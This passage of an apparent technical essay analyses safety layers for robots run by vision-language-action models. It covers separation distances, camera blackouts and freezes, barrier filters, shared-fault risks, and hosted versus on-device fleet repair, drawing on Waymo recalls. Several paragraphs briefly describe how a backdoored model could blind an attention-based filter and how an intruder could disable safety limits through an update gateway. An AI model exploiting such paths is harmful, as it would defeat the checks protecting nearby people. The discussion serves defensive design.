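Factories already have rules for this in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, Part 2 of the 2025 edition now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work beside people. It covers three ways of working together: a person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can limit how hard it presses on anyone it touches, or the robot can keep its distance.

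The last of these is speed and separation monitoring. The gap between person and robot may never fall below a protective distance, as Omron's *Collaborative Robots Speed and Separation* puts it, and the robot may change speed as the gap changes. Before margins,

gap = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance

If a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot moving at 1 metre a second, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop, the gap needed is 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres. The person covers 0.8 metres of that. The full formula adds margins for how far a person's arm can reach into the monitored area before a sensor detects it, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) lists these terms.

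Now suppose the robot relies on a hosted model to notice the person. A request took 139 milliseconds on Physical Intelligence's mobile robot. Adding that to the reaction time makes the gap 1.6 × 0.639 + 1 × 0.239 + 0.2, or about 1.46 metres. The table repeats the calculation for slower robots with the same brakes.

| Robot's speed | Gap with an onboard check | Gap with a hosted check |
|---|---|---|
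| 1 m/s | 1.10 m | 1.46 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.58 m | 0.87 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.36 m | 0.61 m |

At full speed, the clear circle around the robot grows from 3.8 to 6.7 square metres. With the longest delay in Physical Intelligence's tests, 339 milliseconds, the robot would need nearly 2 metres of clearance. If the server stops responding, the robot never receives the order to stop, so no clearance is large enough. This is a stronger reason than floor space to keep the stop function on board or on site.

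*Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which sensors built into the workcell rather than the robot detect people. These sensors keep working when the robot's own cameras fail.

### Black and frozen cameras

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested what VLAs do when a camera fails. They gave π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T either black images or a frozen image from one of two cameras, one showing the whole scene and the other mounted on the robot's wrist. The table covers π0.5, which also received the robot's joint readings, in 150 simulated attempts per condition with the fault present from the start.

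| Camera fault | Task success | Moved another object over 2 cm | Pressed with over 100 newtons for a quarter of a second | Joint exceeded its speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

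A frozen picture was far more dangerous than a black one. With a frozen wrist camera, the commands matched normal ones almost perfectly for the first second but had little in common with them after two and a half seconds. This is probably because the picture never shows the arm getting closer, so the model keeps commanding more movement. Black pictures were worse for dropped objects. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, models that had learned to work without joint readings dropped the object in 28.7% of attempts with π0.5 and 42.7% with GR00T.

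On a real arm, with ten attempts per condition, π0.5 put a block in a bowl ten times with working cameras, nine times with a black scene camera, five times with a frozen scene camera and never with a faulty wrist camera. In two of the nine successes with the black scene camera, the arm also touched something it shouldn't have. The real arm didn't clearly repeat the extreme joint positions from the simulation, so the most extreme simulated figures may not carry over to real arms.

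Suh and colleagues also tried to make the model itself more robust. One method replaces the faulty camera's input with an average of normal inputs. When the scene camera's image went black, this method raised task success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of attempts that moved other objects from 6.7% to 13.3%. Limits on speed and force would apply even if the model handled the fault badly.

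An onboard program can also detect a frozen camera directly and start a safe stop after a few identical consecutive frames. This check can't detect a server that keeps reusing an old image while all the cameras work. The timer on the age of each chunk's source image covers that case, as long as the server returns an identifier for the image it used.

### Filters tested on VLAs

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) puts a barrier filter between π0.5 and a robot arm. At the start of a task, a vision-language model identifies the object to avoid, a detector locates it, and the system fits an egg-shaped zone around it. A simple tracking program moves the zone with the object. The filter keeps five similar zones, on the gripper, wrist and forearm, away from the hazard's zone. The simulated tests covered 3,744 attempts with stationary or moving hazards.

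| Result | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Moved the hazard by more than 1 mm (simulation) | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Moved it and touched it (simulation) | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| Finished the task (simulation) | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Finished without moving the hazard (simulation) | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Touched the hazard (real arm) | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Finished the task (real arm) | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

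The filter took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop processor, compared with 177 milliseconds for each call to the VLA, so computing power is no reason to leave it out. The real-arm test was small, and a person moved the hazard by hand, but the difference in its results was large enough that it is unlikely to be chance.

A filter that still lets the arm disturb the hazard in more than a quarter of attempts is useful near a vase but not nearly good enough around a person. In one set of tests, the filter cut collisions from 46% to 22%. Giving it the hazard's exact shape and movement only reduced them to 18%, so much of the remaining problem lies outside its perception. The filter doesn't protect the elbow and upper arm, and it only estimates how the other parts will move. When it finds no command that meets the condition, the current version carries out the model's original command and logs the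 event, which is convenient for an experiment but the wrong default for a product.

Park and colleagues chose an emergency stop for that case. Their filter uses the VLA's internal attention values to identify the object the VLA is reaching for, and treats every other object as an obstacle. In simulations with moving obstacles, π0.5 collided in 48.5–90% of attempts without the filter and 14–34% with it, depending on the group of tasks.

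This is clever and adds little computation, since the VLA already computes those values, but it makes the filter depend on the model it is supposed to restrain. If a backdoor sends the hand towards the wrong object, the filter removes that object from its list of obstacles. If the VLA is hosted, its provider would also have to supply those values, as with the backdoor detectors.

### How a safety layer becomes a common cause

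A safety layer can easily share its cameras with the model, and then one camera fault can make both fail. On Agarwal's real arm, one external camera supplied both the VLA and the filter. If it froze, the VLA would move the arm according to an old picture, while the filter would keep the arm away from where the hazard used to be. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter that uses only colour images to help mobile robots avoid people. This saves the cost of a laser scanner, but darkness or glare could blind both the filter and a camera-based model.

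The fleet in the earlier example has ten dangerous arm swings a day. If the safety layer misses one swing in 1,000, for reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes, a dangerous swing gets past it about every 100 days. But if 5% of the swings come from a camera fault that also blinds the layer, one gets past it about every two days.

Updates are another shared path. If the operator sends new safety software through the same gateway that delivers action chunks, an intruder on the gateway can switch off the limits and then command a harmful movement. The safety layer should accept updates only with a separate key, preferably from someone at the site, and never on the same day as a new model checkpoint. Its distance and speed settings need the same protection as its code. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 includes requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety.

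The layer also needs its own computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex protects a machine only if the fallback and the decision module run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with other programs, the machine loses that protection when the operating system crashes.

A safety layer that is separate from the model is still usually identical on every robot in the fleet. A bug that made it block every command would stop all the robots at once, causing stalls and queues for remote help like those in Wuhan and San Francisco. It would be worse if the layer stopped blocking anything, because the bug would stay hidden until the model made a mistake. Operators can test for this by regularly sending each robot, in an empty workspace, a command that breaks a rule and checking that the layer blocks it.

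### Walking robots

A safety layer can respond to every danger by cutting the power to an arm on a bench, but a walking robot needs the controlled stop described earlier as its fallback. The layer must also start that stop sooner, because the robot may need another step before it can stand still.

ISO is still developing a safety standard for industrial robots that balance themselves. The proposal for it, published by the British manufacturing association MTA, noted that no ISO safety standard covered such robots. ISO 10218 addresses industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of travel that need active control to stay upright. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, an early stage at which much can still change. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to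 *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, which sells robot parts and sits on the working group. If the timeline holds, the standard will appear around mid-2028, so companies that put humanoids in factories before then have to set their own rules for stopping safely.

### Scalding soup and the wrong pills

A robot can hurt someone while staying within every limit on speed, force and distance. It can hand over a bowl of scalding soup slowly and gently, or bring a patient another patient's pills. A barrier function needs a quantity to measure, and the robot cannot determine from distance or force what is in the bowl or whose name is on the bottle.

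The industrial standard, ISO 10218-2, excludes healthcare, household robots, places open to the public, the processing of food and medicines, and dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid (ISO, 2025). It therefore doesn't cover a robot in a hospital or café. The planned European version of the standard for self-balancing robots also excludes dangerous loads, according to DIN, the German standards body.

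Runtime checks in self-driving cars have a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most of these checks cover collisions, road boundaries and local manoeuvres, but not whether a high-level command still allows the car to finish its trip and stay out of restricted areas. For robots with a planning model, this means the safety layer can let a wrong step through as long as the arm carries it out smoothly.

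Checking what a command means requires understanding the scene, which in practice takes another model. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that take their rules in words. They reduced collisions, but on two of the tasks the collision rate stayed high when the filter worked from images instead of exact positions. *SAFE* (2025) predicts failure from a VLA's internal values, which look alike across tasks when the robot is failing. On unfamiliar tasks it averaged 78 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It could help a robot decide when to ask for help, but that score is too low for a last line of defence. It also depends on the VLA it is checking, whose internal values may show no sign of failure when it picks up the wrong bottle.

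Agarwal's filter is a small example of how a model-based check can go wrong. In six of 624 attempts, the vision-language model gave the hazard the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter guarded a different object. The average collision rate didn't reveal the problem. In a fleet, every robot that met that hazard could make the same mistake.

A checker that resembles the planner is even weaker, because the two tend to make the same mistakes, as the language-model judges did. If both also receive the same frozen picture, the checker adds almost nothing.

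Some checks on what a robot is handling don't need a model. A pharmacy robot can scan the barcode on a bottle and compare it with the prescription, and a temperature sensor in the gripper can block the handover of anything above a set limit. A barcode scanner doesn't make the same errors as a vision model, and engineers can test it as thoroughly as a speed limit. But these checks cover only the dangers that someone listed in advance, so a hospital still needs a nurse to look at what the robot has brought.

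## Whether central hosting makes fleets easier to fix

When a fleet shows a danger that no onboard rule covers, its operator has to change the software behind every robot. Supporters of central hosting say its main strength is that the operator makes this change only once.

### The case for central repair

Physical Intelligence and LiveKit both mention easy updates as a benefit of hosting. They mainly mean convenience, but easy updates also support a stronger claim, that hosted fleets are safer.

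A fix on the server takes effect with each robot's next request, so no robot can stay on the old version. Suppose instead that a fleet of 1,000 robots runs the model on-device, a fault occurs once in every 1,000 robot-hours, and 50 of the robots never install the fix. If those 50 run day and night, they will still have 1.2 faults a day, or about 440 a year.

Rare faults also show up sooner when one provider sees every robot's data. If a fault occurs once every 10,000 robot-hours, a customer with 20 robots would see it about every three weeks and might dismiss each case as bad luck. A provider with 1,000 robots would see it every ten hours and could compare cases. If the cause is unclear and the danger serious, the provider can switch the service off.

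### The case against

With central hosting, a bad change reaches robots by the same path as a fix and just as quickly. A customer that runs the model on its robots can protect itself by letting other companies install an update first, trying it on one robot for a month, or refusing it. Letting others go first only helps if they report problems, and waiting delays good fixes by just as long.

One model fix reaches every robot only if the robots share a checkpoint, and each of Physical Intelligence's customers has its own. If the flaw is in the base model, the company has to correct the base, retrain each customer's version and wait while the customers test the results. Changes to the shared serving software reach every customer at once, whether they fix a flaw or introduce one.

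Switching off a hosted model affects the robots the same way an outage does, so it is only as safe as the robots' ability to stop safely without the model.

Several of the advantages come from having one owner rather than from hosting. A company that owns all its robots can send updates to on-device models, make sure every robot installs them and collect incident reports from the whole fleet. Hosting makes updates faster, because the robots have nothing to download. It also makes them more certain to reach every robot, because one that reconnects after a month in a storeroom gets the current model straight away.

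### Seven cars in the roadworks

No provider of hosted robot models seems to have published a record of its repairs. Waymo has the best public record of fleet-wide repair, but its driving model runs in the car. Its filings refer to the software on each vehicle, which kept working during the San Francisco blackout. Waymo's history is evidence about updating a whole fleet from one place, not about remote inference. Waymo also owns every car it updates, so it doesn't have to persuade customers to install anything.

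Seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026 by driving between the cones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report describes all seven entries in the same way, which suggests a single site, though it doesn't name one. The software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had prioritised avoiding another hazard, or both. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one such incident that month, said his car sped up among the construction signs and that police chased it.

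Six Waymo cars had already driven past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. It restricted freeway driving again after the Bay Area entries, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The recall's software update recognised roadworks better and slowed cars that might be in them. Waymo installed the update between 16 and 29 June and began returning cars to the freeway on 25 June.

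The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three happened even though Waymo had tightened its limits on 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo added further limits on 10 and 11 November.

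*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department pointed to three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 and another that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the closure incident to 5 November, before the tighter limits. After the ban, Waymo stopped freeway driving in all its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It still had no final fix at the end of the month, and the cars are staying off freeways for now.

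The record supports one part of the case for central repair, which is that a large fleet reveals rare faults sooner. There were eleven entries in 40 days among 4,488 cars, or about one for every 16,000 car-days, and Waymo recognised a pattern within weeks. The rate is higher for cars that use freeways, but a firm with 20 such cars might still wait two years to see its first entry.

Shared faults also cluster in time. At least 15 of the 24 entries in these accounts happened on three days. When cars with the same software meet the same misleading cones on the same day, many of them can make the same mistake.

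Waymo changed how its cars handled closures after the April entries and again in June, but neither change ended the problem. Wherever the model runs, keeping cars away from a danger is much quicker than teaching them to handle it. After a car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. A letter from NHTSA confirms that every affected car had these limits by 20 April, when Waymo was still developing the repair.

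### The school-bus update

Waymo also had a bad update reach its whole fleet. Its software includes a feature that keeps cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could drive on while the red lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this before the release.

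Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, nearly four weeks after issuing it. The first known incident came on 22 September, so the fault went unnoticed in the weeks before broad deployment. The repair took 56 days from that incident.

| Stage | Dates in 2025 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo finds the cause and decides on an urgent fix | 22 September to 30 October | 38 |
| It tests the fix | 30 October to 5 November | 6 |
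| It installs the fix on all affected cars | 5 to 17 November | 12 |

Central hosting would have shortened only the last stage, which took 12 days, or about a fifth of the total. Part of that time was Waymo's choice, because it installed the fix in steps. Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and there were no collisions.

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the fix. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin, including ones on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* states that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported the fix complete.

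Most of the incidents could fall after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply, because Waymo had the faulty release in wide use for about two months before it finished the repair, and nearly a year passed between the repair and the inquiry. Outsiders can't calculate that rate because the regulator marks the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Opening an inquiry isn't a finding that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Still, the later incidents show that installing a fix on every car doesn't guarantee it is complete.

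### What recall dates and crash rates leave out

A recall date is a poor measure of how quickly a company repairs its fleet. On 19 November, the day it filed the closed-lane recall, Waymo also filed one for cars that misjudged an officer's hand signals. It had finished updating the fleet to fix the hand-signal problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One car stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer behind other traffic, and drove on into a collision. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash to 8 May and the start of the updates to mid-September. Waymo therefore finished the repair 13 days before the recall, but about six months after the crash.

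NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that US law requires carmakers to report a safety defect even if they have already repaired it. Waymo issued that recall, over collisions with chains and gates, months after an update had reached all 1,212 cars.

Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company had also put more cars on the road. Waymo said in June that its cars have 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Waymo chose that comparison, so the newspaper's analysis is more independent, but it doesn't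 compare Waymo with human drivers.

A falling crash rate is consistent with frequent fleet-wide updates working, but it could also have other causes, such as changes in where the cars drive. The crash rate also leaves out most of the incidents above. None of the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes led to a collision or injury, so they don't raise it, although a car could have hit a worker in one of those lanes. Waymo's cars can therefore be safer than human drivers on average and still share a dangerous fault.

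### An exposure formula

The earlier formula for faults before a rollback also works for old flaws, with the time split into detection and repair:

expected faults = robots at risk × faults per robot-hour × (hours to detect + hours to repair)

A fleet of 1,000 robots that run day and night, with a flaw that causes one fault per 1,000 robot-hours, would have one fault an hour. If the operator already knows the cause and has a fix ready, a hosted fleet repaired in two hours would have two more faults. An on-device fleet that installs the fix evenly over ten days would have 120 more, or 60 times as many, because the average robot would wait 120 hours for it.

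In either design, all 1,000 robots stay at risk until somebody finds the fault. The middle columns of the table add this detection time.

If the update instead introduces the fault, the hosted fleet receives the bad version all at once and returns to the old one in two hours. The on-device fleet installs it on 100 robots a day, stops when the operator notices the fault, and returns to the old version at the same pace. If the operator notices after one day, only 100 robots have the bad version, and they cause about 1.2 faults while it spreads and another 1.2 while the operator removes it.

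| Time to detect the fault | Old flaw, hosted | Old flaw, on-device | Bad update, hosted | Bad update, on-device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 26 faults | 144 | 26 | 2.4 |
| 7 days | 170 | 288 | 170 | 118 |
| 38 days | 914 | 1,032 | 914 | 912 |

If the operator notices a problem within a day, the hosted fleet has less than a fifth as many faults from an old flaw as a fleet that installs updates over ten days, but about eleven times as many from a bad update. If noticing takes 38 days, as long as Waymo took from the first known school-bus incident to its decision to send an urgent fix, the design makes little difference. The ten-day installation finishes long before anyone notices the problem, so installing slowly no longer protects the fleet.

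The table also assumes that detection takes the same time in both fleets, which favours the one that updates slowly. An operator may instead need a certain number of cases before it sees a pattern. If it needs ten, the hosted fleet reaches them in ten hours and has 12 faults in all. The on-device fleet takes nearly three days to reach its tenth fault, by which time 289 robots have the bad version. Removing that version at the same pace adds about ten more faults, for a total of 20. Slow installation therefore limits the damage when investigators need time, but not when they need more cases.

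A hosted operator can release ordinary updates in stages and still use the two-hour switch to roll them back. For a bad update that someone notices within a day, this combination beats both columns, and on-device fleets can't easily roll back as fast. The combination works only if the provider resists pressure to send a quick fix for a serious fault to everyone at once, because testing is most likely to be short in that situation.

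The formula weights all faults equally, but a fault that makes a robot swing an arm at a worker may call for different choices than one that makes it drop a T-shirt. When a fault is dangerous, the operator can stop the robots first and repair them later. In either design, stopping the robots ends the exposure at once, as long as they can still receive the order.

### Hosted, split and on-device fleets compared

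The following comparison assumes that all robots in a fleet share one checkpoint, that the operator doesn't stage updates, and that no onboard safety layer intervenes.

| | Hosted | Split | On-device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Every robot on the service stops, a π0 robot within about a second | The small model continues briefly on old guidance, then has to stop | The robots keep working but may lose remote assistance |
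| Intrusion into the serving path | The attacker can alter every movement | The attacker can alter the guidance behind every movement | Robots receive no movements over the network, but an attacker can still target the update system |
| Poisoned update | It reaches every robot with the next request, and rollback is as quick | It reaches the remote model at once and the small model as robots install it | It spreads as robots install it, and removing it takes as long |
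| Accidental change | It can happen without notice, even under a pinned name | The remote half can change without notice and may no longer match the half on the robot | It happens only when someone installs new software |
| Repair speed once a fix exists | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours for the remote half, days for the half on the robot | Days, and longer for robots that are offline or whose owners skip the update |
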